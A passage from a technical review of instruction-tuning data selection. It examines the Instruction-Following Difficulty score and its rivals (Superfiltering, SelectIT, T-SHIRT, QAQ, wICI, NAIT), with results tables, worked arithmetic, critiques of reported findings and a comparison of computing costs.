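The quotation has the lowest score under the first formula and the second-highest under the other, where it overtakes the poem. The model has nearly memorised the sentence, so the loss is low even without the instruction. Since a loss can't fall below zero, the perplexity form can't fall below exp(−0.497), or 0.61, for this answer, however much the instruction helps. Any text that a model has memorised will get a fairly high score under this form. The ratio of losses is also unreliable for such texts, because it divides by a very small number. Losses of 0.04 and 0.05 differ only trivially, but their ratio is 0.80, the same as for pair C.

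Papers use both formulas and call both IFD. *Quality over Quantity* and *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) divide losses. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides perplexities and computes the score with a much smaller model. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also divides perplexities, and uses the score to choose between an example and its rewrite. *Superfiltering* describes the score as comparing "losses or perplexities", as if they were interchangeable. Readers need to check which formula each paper uses before comparing results.

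### Warm-up, scoring and retraining

Li and colleagues' procedure has three phases. The first is a short warm-up, because a base model may make little use of an instruction. They represent each instruction in the pool by the average of the model's final-layer activations and group the instructions into 100 clusters. They then draw ten examples from each cluster and train the model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch, which is about eight updates at their batch size of 128.

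In the second phase, the warmed-up model scores the whole pool, which takes two runs through the model per example and no text generation. In the third phase, the researchers discard every example that scores above 1, rank the rest, and train the original base model on the top 5%, 10% or 15%. Because the scores are continuous, they rarely tie, so a researcher can select a subset of any size, which ChatGPT's half-point grades don't allow. Li and colleagues can't say what size is best in general, but they recommend the top 10% as a safe choice.

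The top 5% of Alpaca is about 2,600 examples. Training on them for three epochs takes about 61 updates, compared with about 1,219 for the full dataset.

### Results on Alpaca and WizardLM

With GPT-4 as the judge, a LLaMA 7B model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca beat the official Alpaca model. The team also used the WizardLM dataset, first removing refusals, which cut it from 70,000 examples to 63,655. There they needed the top 10% to beat a model trained on all of it. The scores on AlpacaEval and on benchmarks with fixed answers are more mixed. The table's average covers four benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

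| Student and pool | Share used | Average | ARC | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, Alpaca | 100% | 50.21 | 42.65 | 41.73 | 26.46 |
| | 5% | 52.06 | 53.92 | 36.51 | 34.74 |
| LLaMA 7B, WizardLM | 100% | 52.79 | 53.07 | 37.75 | 61.99 |
| | 10% | 51.59 | 52.90 | 33.08 | 61.44 |
| LLaMA2 7B, Alpaca | 100% | 55.25 | 54.35 | 47.02 | 27.75 |
| | 5% | 55.78 | 57.94 | 44.19 | 36.78 |
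| LLaMA2 13B, Alpaca | 100% | 58.78 | 57.59 | 54.05 | 35.00 |
| | 5% | 61.21 | 62.37 | 55.65 | 46.82 |

On AlpacaEval, selection from Alpaca raised the win rate by 8 to 12 points for all three students. The rise in the benchmark average for LLaMA 7B comes almost entirely from ARC, and the average of the other three benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 51.4. The ARC gain can't be attributed to selection by IFD, because a model trained on a random 5% of Alpaca scored 53.52 on ARC. The official Alpaca model's ARC score of 42.65 is the outlier, since every other model in the table scored above 52.

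MMLU fell by 5.2 points for LLaMA 7B and by 2.8 for LLaMA2 7B, but rose by 1.6 for LLaMA2 13B. With 10% of Alpaca instead of 5%, LLaMA2 7B scored 46.64, recovering nearly all of the 2.8 points. Selection therefore does not always lower MMLU, and its effect may depend on how many examples remain and how capable the student is.

Three people also compared answers to 100 prompts, 20 from each of the five test sets. By majority vote, the model trained on 5% of Alpaca had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses against the official model, for a winning score of 1.23, nearly three standard errors above a draw. The model trained on 10% of WizardLM had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, for a score of 1.06, within one standard error of a draw. It roughly matched the model trained on the full dataset, as it also did on AlpacaEval, but the evidence that it was better comes from GPT-4's verdicts. Evol-Instruct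 had already made the WizardLM instructions harder, so there may have been fewer trivial examples to remove.

The official WizardLM model was harder to match. Li and colleagues needed 40% of the data to come close, scoring 65.09 on AlpacaEval against the official model's 67.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to their model, which was trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, while the limit for the official model was 2,048.

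The models trained on selected data did poorly on coding, as AlpaGasus did. On the coding questions in the Vicuna test set, the model trained on selected Alpaca examples won 14% and lost 43%, and the one trained on selected WizardLM examples won none and lost 71%. Li and colleagues suspect that 7B base models are poor at code and maths and need more examples to learn them. However, the coding set is tiny, and the model trained on selected WizardLM examples won twice as often as it lost on the maths questions in the larger WizardLM test set.

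### Comparisons with other ways of choosing 5%

To test whether the score itself matters, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of the same size chosen in four other ways: at random, from every cluster for diversity alone, by lowest IFD score, and by highest loss given the instruction. ChatGPT judged the models from all four kinds of subset worse than the official Alpaca model. Three people then compared each of the models trained on 5% of the data with the high-IFD model on 100 prompts. The wins, ties and losses below are the high-IFD model's.

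| How the 5% was chosen | Wins–ties–losses | Winning score | Benchmark average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High IFD | – | – | 52.06 | 36.51 |
| Random | 58–23–19 | 1.39 | 50.61 | 32.90 |
| Diversity only | 61–21–18 | 1.43 | 49.48 | 29.19 |
| Low IFD | 87–8–5 | 1.82 | 50.77 | 34.83 |
| High loss | 76–15–9 | 1.67 | 47.51 | 35.41 |

The advantage over random selection is about five standard errors, much stronger evidence than the comparison with full Alpaca. It also rules out the explanation that any small sample would have worked. Shang and colleagues found that random samples of 2,600 beat full Alpaca with newer Llama models, but here, with the original LLaMA, random samples did worse than the full dataset. The high-IFD model also beat the random one on MMLU, so the drop in MMLU score from 41.73 seems to come from training on fewer examples rather than from selecting them by IFD.

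The high-loss model did badly in both kinds of test, which supports dividing by the loss on the answer alone. The other result is more puzzling. People preferred the high-IFD model's answers to the low-IFD model's in 87 of 100 cases, but the low-IFD model did slightly better on the benchmarks than the model trained on randomly selected data. The damage appears only in open-ended answers, although Li and colleagues write that low scores damage the model's "intrinsic performance". Low-IFD examples may teach a model to write the wrong kind of answer without damaging its knowledge.

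The warm-up matters less than the score. When the researchers skipped it and scored the pool with the raw base model, the top 10% of Alpaca still beat the full dataset, though this result was the weakest of the settings they tried. Warming up on 100 examples helped slightly and 300 helped clearly, but 500 gave no further gain. If the batch size stayed at 128, 300 examples are only two or three updates, in which a model could adapt to a template but hardly learn a skill. For the LLaMA2 models, the researchers dropped the warm-up and used a prompt template from Vicuna instead.

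The method used to pick the 1,000 warm-up examples made little difference. With a diverse set, models trained on the top 5%, 10% and 15% had winning scores of 1.050, 1.097 and 1.064 against full Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge. The scores were 1.007, 1.047 and 1.077 with a random set, and 1.057, 1.072 and 1.096 with a set chosen by the raw model's IFD scores. The standard error is just under 0.03, so these differences could easily be noise. Some of the scores are also too close to 1 to show an improvement over full Alpaca.

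But too much training made the scorer worse. When the researchers used the finished Alpaca model to score the pool, the winning scores fell to 0.968, 0.999 and 1.005. They attribute the drop to the gap between a fully trained model and the raw model that will learn from the selection. Memorization may also contribute, since the finished model had trained on every answer three times and a low loss could mean that it remembered the answer.

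### Tests with newer students

Two later papers use the perplexity form of IFD as one of their baselines. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, which pairs Alpaca's instructions with answers from GPT-4. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and averaged each model's scores over eight benchmarks. Llama scored 46.94 with the IFD selection, 42.99 with a random one and 42.23 with the full dataset. Qwen scored 56.81, 49.70 and 52.50, respectively.

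Most of IFD's advantage over random selection comes from one benchmark, the GSM8K maths problems. Llama scored 51.63 on it with the IFD selection and 30.71 with the random one, while Qwen scored 86.50 and 33.13. On the other seven benchmarks, IFD was ahead by an average of only 1.5 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. Qwen scored 77.10 on GSM8K with the full dataset, so its low score with the random selection may reflect a problem with answer format more than a loss of mathematical ability.

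The gain on AlpacaEval also disappeared in this test. Fu and colleagues used the version that adjusts for answer length. Llama scored 8.20 with IFD selection and 8.13 with random selection, while Qwen scored 16.01 with IFD and 16.45 with random selection. Selecting the 5% of examples with the longest answers worked about as well as IFD on the overall average, with 46.82 for Llama and 56.88 for Qwen.

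Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, compared training on the top 10% of examples by IFD with training on the full dataset. They ran four comparisons, one for each pairing of a model (Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) with a dataset (Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM), and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The models trained on the IFD subsets had winning scores between 1.19 and 1.29. The comparisons had no random baseline, so part of the gain may come from training on less data, regardless of how it was selected.

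The same IFD models scored 2.4 to 6.6 points below the models trained on the full data in all four comparisons on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether an answer meets explicit requirements such as a word limit or a required format. Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends on having enough data, and the other selection methods they tested, including their own, also fell short of the full data. But the kind of example that IFD removes could also contribute to the lower scores.

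### What the score selects

Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from the instructions in the top and bottom 5% of Alpaca. The most common combinations at the top were "write story" (119 examples), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). Requests for stories, including 44 cases of "create story", make up about a tenth of the top 5%. At the bottom, the most common were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89) and "change sentence" (37), along with requests to classify or translate a sentence or replace a word.

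These low-scoring tasks mostly require the model to do exactly what the instruction says, which is close to what IFEval measures. Filtering them out could plausibly make the model worse at following instructions literally, but the IFEval results can't confirm this without a random baseline.

Li and colleagues also had ChatGPT rate 100 instructions from each end of the ranking. It rated the high-scoring instructions higher on scope, complexity, depth and required knowledge, but lower on simplicity and clarity. The two groups occupied separate regions on a map of the instructions. The selection therefore doesn't cover the whole pool evenly, which the researchers take as evidence against the assumption that selected data should be as diverse as possible.

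"From Quantity to Quality" concludes that IFD works because it finds instructions that demand creativity and deep understanding. The selected stories and explanations are consistent with this but don't establish it. The score directly measures how little the instruction helps the model predict one particular answer, and a difficult task is only one possible reason for that.

### Difficult tasks, open-ended prompts and wrong answers

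An open-ended prompt gets a high score even if the task is easy. One of the selected examples asks for a story about a journey in space, and the answer is about a man named Andrew who sets off for the stars. The instruction makes words such as "space" more likely, but it doesn't help the model predict the hero's name or what he will find. Thousands of other stories would have been equally good, so a model could write excellent space stories and still have a high loss on this one.

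Long answers push the score up further, since an instruction often has its greatest effect at the start of the answer. Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 per token on its own, and the instruction lowers the total loss by 12 over the first few words and has no effect after that. In a 20-token answer, the reduction is 0.6 per token and the ratio is 0.70. In a 300-token answer, it is 0.04 per token and the ratio is 0.98. The longer answer gets a much higher difficulty score, although the instruction lowers the total loss by the same amount in both. *ProDS* (2025), which presents a competing selection method, reports that the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD has longer answers than the data its own method selects.

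This effect probably explains the coronavirus example's score. The answer opens with "Coronavirus is a type of virus", which repeats the topic of the instruction. Once the model has seen those words, the instruction does little to help it predict the rest, so the high score doesn't show that the model follows the instruction poorly. Fu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the instruction raises the log-probability of every token by only 0.01. The score is then about 0.99 and the example ranks near the top, although no part of the answer depends on the instruction.

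A wrong answer can also produce a high score, but how high depends on its length. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021), Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta studied classification tasks, where the answers are very short labels. They trained one model on texts with their labels and another on the labels alone, then compared the probabilities the two models gave to the dataset's label for each example. This is essentially the comparison behind the perplexity form of IFD. Some of the hardest examples by this measure were mislabeled. In a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, one of the hardest was "Cynthia chewed.", marked as ungrammatical. The text made that label about eleven times less likely, which corresponds to an IFD score of about 11, so the threshold of 1 would remove the example.

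The threshold offers no such protection in a long answer. A correct 100-token answer with an average loss of 2.0 alone and 1.2 after the instruction has a ratio of 0.60. If replacing one name with a wrong one adds 5 to the total loss after the instruction and nothing to the loss alone, the average after the instruction rises by 0.05 and the ratio becomes 0.625. The score hardly changes, so IFD neither catches the mistake nor noticeably favours it. An answer that misses the question completely is a bigger problem, because it can score just below 1 and rank among the best.

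Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built LLaVAR-2, a dataset of questions about images that contain text, such as posters and magazine covers, with this problem in mind. In *A High-Quality Text-Rich Image Instruction Tuning Dataset via Hybrid Instruction Generation*, they treat a low IFD as a sign that the question and answer fit together. They multiply it by a similar ratio that measures how much the image helps the model predict the whole exchange, and discard the 70% of examples with the highest product. They report that many of the discarded answers had little to do with the question.

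So one team keeps roughly the end of the ranking that the other throws away. Both choices can make sense because the pools are different. A question about the date on a poster has one right answer, so an answer that remains hard to predict is probably wrong, but a good story is always hard to predict. Researchers would need to know which kind of request a new pool mostly contains before using the score on it.

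An unclear instruction is another possible cause, and ChatGPT's low marks for clarity suggest that some of the selected examples have this flaw. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), whose first author also led the original IFD paper, write in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* that a high score suggests an instruction that is "either ambiguous or unhelpful". Yet they use the 200 highest-scoring WizardLM examples as a sample of high-quality data. These examples produced smaller gradients (the adjustments that training makes to a model's weights), spread over more directions, than the 200 lowest-scoring ones. Samples chosen by tag count or by a reward model showed the same contrast, which they interpret as a common sign of quality. Longer answers might also produce it, because the loss averages over more tokens.

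The ambiguity makes changes in the score hard to interpret. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) reports that rewriting instructions to improve them raised their mean IFD from 0.6423 to 0.6823. The paper takes the rise to mean that the new instructions were slightly harder, so easier tasks could not explain the better results. But a clearer instruction ought to make a fitting answer easier to predict, which would lower the score. *Towards Automatic Continual Learning* (2025) gets the direction wrong, saying that a low score means the answer hardly relies on the instruction. A low score means the answer relies on it heavily. For example, the summary of the talk about car maintenance scored 0.36 because it repeats much of the input nearly word for word.

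Small changes in wording can also affect the score. In one Alpaca-GPT4 example, the instruction asks for the average of four numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced "average" with "mean", the score dropped sharply, although the task and the answer stayed the same. A method that keeps only the top 5% of examples could therefore accept one version and reject the other.

Han and Huang tested more directly whether difficult examples are useful by placing each example in the prompt before related tasks and measuring how much it helped the model with them. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top 10% by IFD and the top 10% by helpfulness would share about 10% of their examples. They shared 10.1% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM. The paper's abstract says that difficulty and helpfulness are negatively correlated, but the correlations it reports over the whole pools are positive, at 0.39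 and 0.26. IFD therefore weakly predicts whether an example will help with other tasks, but has almost no predictive value at the top of the ranking, where examples are selected.

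## Other scores a model can compute: small scorers, single tokens, reverse prediction and mutual help

IFD needs two runs of a large model over the whole pool, counts words that have nothing to do with the instruction, and can't distinguish a hard answer from a wrong one. Researchers have since proposed scores that address each problem, and some of their results cast doubt on IFD's premise that a model learns most from the examples it finds hard.

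### A small model as the scorer

Scoring Alpaca with LLaMA2-7B took 161 minutes, longer than the training that followed. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues cut this to 8 minutes by scoring with GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. They used GPT-2 as released, without warm-up training, and still discarded pairs that scored above 1 and selected the highest-scoring pairs below it.

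The substitution makes sense only if the same examples are difficult for small and large models. To check, the researchers used each model to rank the examples in three datasets by IFD, then compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Pool | Rank correlation, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B | Shared examples in top 5% | In top 10% | In top 15% |
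|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 41% | 49% |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.79 | 24% | 40% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 54% | 61% |

The rankings agree fairly well over the whole pool but much less at the top, the only part selection uses. Unrelated rankings would share 5% of their top 5%, so GPT-2 does far better than chance, but on Alpaca-GPT4 about three quarters of its choices differ from the larger model's. A somewhat bigger scorer doesn't reliably help, since GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, shared only 18% of its choices with the larger model on that dataset.

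LLaMA2-7B gave worse answers when trained on GPT-2's selections than on its own. With GPT-4 as judge, its winning score against training on full Alpaca was 1.133 with GPT-2's top 5%, 1.303 with its own 5%, and 0.936 with a random 5%. In direct comparisons with the self-selected data, GPT-2's selection scored 0.853 at 5%, 0.761 at 10% and 0.927 at 15%. With 218 test prompts, the standard error is about 0.06, so the first two are clear losses. On benchmarks with fixed answers, though, the two 5% selections averaged almost the same, 55.67 and 55.78.

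Evidence from gradient-based selection, which scores examples by how they would change the model's weights, is also mixed. *SPICE* (2026) reports that selection works best when the student scores the examples itself, and that scores from a different model family transfer poorly. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) finds that larger stand-ins for the student generally select better data, but that a stand-in occasionally selects better than the student itself.

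### Asking the model for a rating

IFD measures predictability, not whether an answer is good. A grader such as ChatGPT is meant to measure that, but it costs money and gives thousands of examples the same grade. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, had open models rate each pair from 1 to K, with K set to 5, and read the probabilities of the five digits instead of a written grade. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and take the most probable digit as the base rating. They then multiply it by a measure of the model's confidence:

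$$S^{\text{token}} = S^{\text{base}} \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P'_i - P'_{S^{\text{base}}}\right|$$

Suppose a model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.2, 3 a probability of 0.1, and 1 and 2 a probability of 0.05 each. The other four probabilities differ from 0.6 by an average of 0.5, which is the confidence, so the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0.

The confidence term is flawed because it ignores how the remaining probability is spread across the other digits. The probabilities add up to 1, so the term simplifies to (K × P′ − 1)/(K − 1), where P′ is the probability of the winning digit. If the model assigns a probability of 0.51 to 5 and 0.49 to 4, the pair scores 1.94. If it assigns a probability of 1 to 2, the pair scores 2.0, so the worse pair ranks higher.

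The next step repeats the rating with five differently worded prompts and lowers the score if the results disagree:

$$S^{\text{sent}} = \frac{\text{mean of the } S^{\text{token}} \text{ scores}}{1 + \alpha \times \text{their standard deviation}}$$

The researchers set α to 0.2. Finally, they average over several models, weighting each by its number of parameters θ:

$$S^{\text{model}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\theta_i}{\sum_{j}\theta_j}\, S_i^{\text{sent}}$$

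SelectIT combines scores from the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, weighted by parameter count, so the 70B model carries 78% of the weight. The training data for a 7B student is therefore selected mostly by the scores of a model ten times its size, although the paper presents the method as needing no outside model.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B on the top 20% of Alpaca-GPT4, about 10,400 examples, and averaged six benchmarks over three runs. SelectIT scored 36.2, compared with 35.4 for IFD, 34.8 for AlpaGasus and 34.1 for both the full dataset and a random 20%. The confidence step alone scored only 34.5, while agreement across prompts scored 35.3 and agreement across models 35.1. The confidence step's weaker result is consistent with the flaw in the confidence term. For the 13B student, choosing the longest 20% of examples matched SelectIT at 47.1.

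### Informative tokens and stable scores

A model that has just read "the famous scientist Albert" will predict "Einstein" whatever the question was. Fu and colleagues designed T-SHIRT to leave such tokens out of the score. For each answer token, they calculate how much the instruction changes its log-probability:

$$\Delta_t = \log P(a_t \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}) - \log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

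The perplexity form of IFD is exp(−average Δ) over all the tokens in an answer, where Δ is the change in a token's log-probability when the instruction is added. T-SHIRT ranks every answer token in the pool by the absolute value of its Δ and averages only over those in the top 75% or 50%. With GPT-2 as the scorer, that absolute value was at most 0.01 for about 22% of the tokens in Alpaca-GPT4.

Leaving these tokens out should reduce IFD's preference for long answers. Suppose an instruction raises the total log-probability of an answer by 12, all within the first 20 tokens. A 20-token answer then has an IFD of exp(−0.6), or 0.55, and a 300-token answer has an IFD of exp(−0.04), or 0.96. If the method drops the 280 unaffected tokens, both answers score 0.55.

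Swapping "average" for "mean" lowered the new score as sharply as it had lowered IFD, so T-SHIRT handles sensitivity to wording separately. It makes 30 copies of each example, adds small random noise to the token embeddings in each copy, and scores them all. It then picks the examples with the highest average scores, taking twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half whose scores vary least across copies.

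With 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and the 75% setting, T-SHIRT averaged 47.71 on eight benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 46.94 for IFD. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the averages were 57.52 and 56.81. On the six benchmarks with fixed answers, Llama scored 60.01 with IFD, 60.66 with token selection alone, 60.84 with the stability step alone, and 60.91 with both. Using both steps improved little on using either one alone, and gains this small could be noise.

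The effect was larger when the researchers kept the half with the most variable scores instead of the least variable, which lowered the average by 2.3 to 4.9 points. Examples with unstable scores do seem to be poor, even if avoiding them improves only slightly on ordinary IFD. T-SHIRT's lead was also small on Magpie, a pool of 300,000 examples that its makers had already filtered. Qwen averaged 69.21 on the six benchmarks when trained on the 10,000 examples T-SHIRT chose and 68.96 when trained on IFD's.

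### Predicting the question from the answer

Neither change helps much if the answer is nonsense. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, studied synthetic programming data, where a low-probability answer may be a difficult piece of code or something the teacher made up. Their score asks how much easier the question becomes to predict once the model has seen the answer. It works in the same direction as reversed IFD (r-IFD), but as a difference instead of a ratio:

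$$\text{RMI}(Q, A) = \log \text{PPL}(Q) - \log \text{PPL}(Q \mid A)$$

Lei and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.25 between reverse mutual information (RMI) and log IFD, although the two scores should in theory contain the same information. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is symmetric, so RMI would be PMI divided by the length of the question, and the log of the perplexity form of IFD would be −PMI divided by the length of the answer. If the lengths were equal, the correlation would be negative. But a language model's predictions in the two directions needn't be consistent. Answer length might explain the positive sign, because a longer answer reveals more about the question, which raises RMI, and also pushes IFD towards 1.

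One low-scoring example pairs the message "Hi!" with a reply that begins with the stray word "compensated" and offers help with Python. Its RMI is −0.13, which means the reply made the greeting slightly harder to predict. A very high score can also signal a problem. One question asks how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix" into a "fairly crisp supra array", and the answer repeats these invented terms before giving generic code. The repetition makes the question easy to predict, so the RMI is 3.37.

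Easily predicted questions leave little room for improvement, so QAQ sorts the pool into ten groups by the perplexity of the question and ranks examples by RMI within each group. It does this with a strong model (DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B) and a weak one (Qwen3-0.6B), then keeps the 25% of examples whose ranking is furthest above the weak model's under the strong model. The rationale is that a high ranking from the strong model indicates a valid pair, while a low ranking from the weak model indicates that there is still something to learn. QAQ thus selects examples on which the two models disagree, unlike *Superfiltering*, which relies on agreement between small and large models.

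They trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on examples selected from about 310,000 in a reproduction of the WarriorCoder dataset. The final column averages scores on HumanEval, the Python benchmark MBPP, and a stricter version of each.

| Training data | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 78.05 | 71.69 | 70.5 |
| Middle RMI (50th to 75th percentile) | 77.44 | 71.43 | 70.0 |
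| QAQ, strong model ranks higher | 77.44 | 71.43 | 69.9 |
| Reverse of QAQ, weak model ranks higher | 71.34 | 74.87 | 68.9 |
| Highest 25% by RMI | 73.17 | 70.11 | 67.6 |
| Random 25% | 73.78 | 68.52 | 67.4 |
| Lowest 25% by RMI | 72.56 | 65.34 | 65.1 |
| Highest 25% by IFD | 71.95 | 64.81 | 64.5 |

Training on the quarter of the data that QAQ selected nearly matched training on the full pool, with a difference of one problem on HumanEval. However, each result comes from one run, the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each, and the full-data run used a different batch size and learning rate. They also conclude that data with very high or very low RMI is harmful, but the highest quarter did about as well as a random quarter, and only the lowest did clearly worse.

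The results don't fully support the reasoning about strong and weak models either. The reverse selection beat even the full pool on MBPP. Replacing the weak model with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is better at coding than the "strong" model, worked as well or better. Choosing the middle range of one model's scores did just as well and took half the scoring time.

The method did transfer to mathematics. QAQ selected 25% of a pool of 91,000 problems with worked solutions, and a model trained on that selection scored 91.6 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 90.6 for the full pool and 87.8 for a random 25%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 39.9, below the full pool's 42.4 but well above the random selection's 33.3.

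### Examples that help with other examples

Han and Huang score an example by how much it helps with other tasks. They place it in the prompt before a related instruction and measure whether the answer to that instruction becomes easier to predict. An earlier method, NUGGETS, tested every candidate on the same 1,000 or so tasks, which takes about 2,000 runs per candidate. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) abandoned NUGGETS in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* because it would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 graphics processors.

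Han and Huang use only five test tasks, or probes, for each candidate. They find the 32 most similar instructions, group them into five clusters and take the most complex one from each, as judged by DEITA's complexity scorer. The influence of candidate i on probe b is the fall in the probe's IFD:

$$\text{ICI}_{i \to b} = \text{IFD}(A_b \mid Q_b) - \text{IFD}(A_b \mid \text{example } i, Q_b)$$

They multiply each influence by (1 − cosine similarity)/2 and average the five results to get the weighted in-context influence (wICI). If a probe's IFD falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and its similarity to the candidate is 0.6, the influence of 0.10 gets a weight of 0.2 and contributes 0.02 before averaging. The weighting favours candidates that help with less similar tasks. It also favours candidates without close neighbours, because all their probes get larger weights. Finally, a program goes down the ranking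 and skips any example whose similarity to one already chosen is 0.9 or more.

The table shows winning scores against the full dataset for models trained on 10% of it.

| Student and pool | IFD | wICI | wICI without the similarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.198 | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 1.248 | 1.261 | 1.198 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | 1.186 | 1.169 | 1.154 |
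| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 1.294 | 1.308 | 1.239 |

The full method beat IFD in three of the four comparisons, but by less than 0.02, too little to distinguish from noise. Without the similarity rule, it scored below IFD in all four. The IFD baseline had no such rule, so the full method's competitive scores may come more from variety than from influence.

In a separate medical test, Han and Huang did include a random baseline. Llama trained on the 30% of the pool they selected scored 46.03 on the MedQA exam questions, compared with 44.22 for the full pool and 29.53 for a random 30%. The random baseline's score is so close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options that something else may have gone wrong with that model.

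*Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NAIT, which selects training data using neuron activations. NAIT feeds the student examples of a target task, such as school maths, and records how the student's activations change between the first token and the last. It then extracts the main direction of change in each layer and selects the training examples whose activations point most strongly in those directions. LLaMA-2 7B trained on NAIT's top 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 averaged 37.20 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.69 for a random 10% and 37.16 for SelectIT. So NAIT only matched SelectIT, even though it had examples from the same kinds of task as the tests. Its main advantage is that it needs less compute, 1.32 GPU-hours compared with 23.2 for SelectIT.

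### What each score costs

The number of runs per example is a poor measure of how much computation a score takes, because a run through a 70B model takes hundreds of times more than one through GPT-2. The fifth column therefore multiplies runs by parameters. The comparison is rough because it ignores text length, and it assumes that an 8B student does the scoring for wICI.

| Method | What it measures | Model needed | Runs per example | Runs × parameters (billions) | Pool sizes tested |
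|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | How little the instruction helps predict the answer | Student, 7B | 2 | 14 | 52,000 to 1 million |
| Superfiltering | The same | GPT-2, 0.12B | 2 | 0.25 | 52,000 |
| SelectIT | The model's own rating, adjusted for doubt | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 15 | 450 | 52,000 to 1 million |
| T-SHIRT | IFD over informative tokens, and its stability | GPT-2, 0.12B | 60 | 7 | 52,000 and 300,000 |
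| QAQ | How well the answer predicts the question, by two models | 6.7B and 0.6B | 4 | 15 | 91,000 to 310,000 |
| wICI | How much the example helps with related ones | Student, plus DEITA's complexity scorer | 16 | 128 | 52,000 to 70,000 |
| NAIT | Match with activations on a target task | Student, 7B, plus target examples | 1 | 7 | 52,000, plus WizardLM and Orca-GPT4 data |

T-SHIRT needs the most runs but about half the computation of IFD with a 7B model. Its 60 runs took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor for the 52,000 examples in Alpaca-GPT4. SelectIT needs by far the most computation. When Xia and colleagues applied it to pools of about 440,000 and 1 million examples, they saved time by using only one or two small raters, which removes much of the agreement between models that the method relies on. wICI depends indirectly on a stronger model, because it uses DEITA's complexity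 scorer, which learned from ChatGPT's rankings, although Han and Huang list wICI as needing no teacher.

### Whether hard examples teach the most

Several recent papers challenge the preference for hard examples. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests perplexity and other difficulty scores, and argues in its subtitle for "the importance of coverage over difficulty", where coverage means how well a selection represents the whole pool. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that easier examples tend to work better when training data is scarce, and that harder ones become more useful as the amount grows.

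An earlier paper, *Data Whisperer* (2025), reports a similar pattern. Its method selects examples by their usefulness in prompts, and the 1% it chose had lower perplexity than the full dataset on all three tasks examined (biomedical instructions, school maths and dialogue summaries). This shows which examples the method tends to select, but it doesn't compare training on easy examples with training on hard ones.

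Han and Huang found that the hardest examples by IFD are rarely the most helpful ones in prompts, but this is weaker evidence. It is a reason not to use IFD to find examples that help in prompts, but it doesn't mean that hard examples are bad for training.

Part of the disagreement is about what "difficult" means. If it means high perplexity, the older experiments suggest that hard examples make poor training data. In the *Superfiltering* tests, training on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest perplexity gave a winning score of 0.261 against training on the full dataset, compared with 0.936 for a random selection. IFD corrects for text that is hard to predict in any context, and its top 5% did much better than random examples in the same tests. The advice to use easy examples when data is scarce doesn't seem to apply to IFD. With only 5% of Alpaca, the model trained on high-IFD examples gave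 much better open-ended answers than the one trained on low-IFD examples. But many of those high-IFD examples were open-ended requests for stories and explanations, which may not be hard tasks.

The kind of pool matters too. IFD did worse than random selection on WarriorCoder and on a second synthetic coding dataset, where it averaged 59.7 on the four tests compared with 63.7 for random selection. Lei and colleagues blame invented answers, which can look as difficult as good ones. If they are right, a researcher with a noisy pool should remove the bad pairs before looking for hard ones, and IFD's cutoff at 1 isn't enough to do that.

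## Rewriting examples with a teacher's feedback, and letting the student choose

Removing a bad pair also throws away its instruction, which may have been fine. Rewriting the pair can save the instruction, but rewriting can also spoil good pairs, so some researchers use the student's losses to decide which rewrites to keep.

### Criticism that leads to a rewrite

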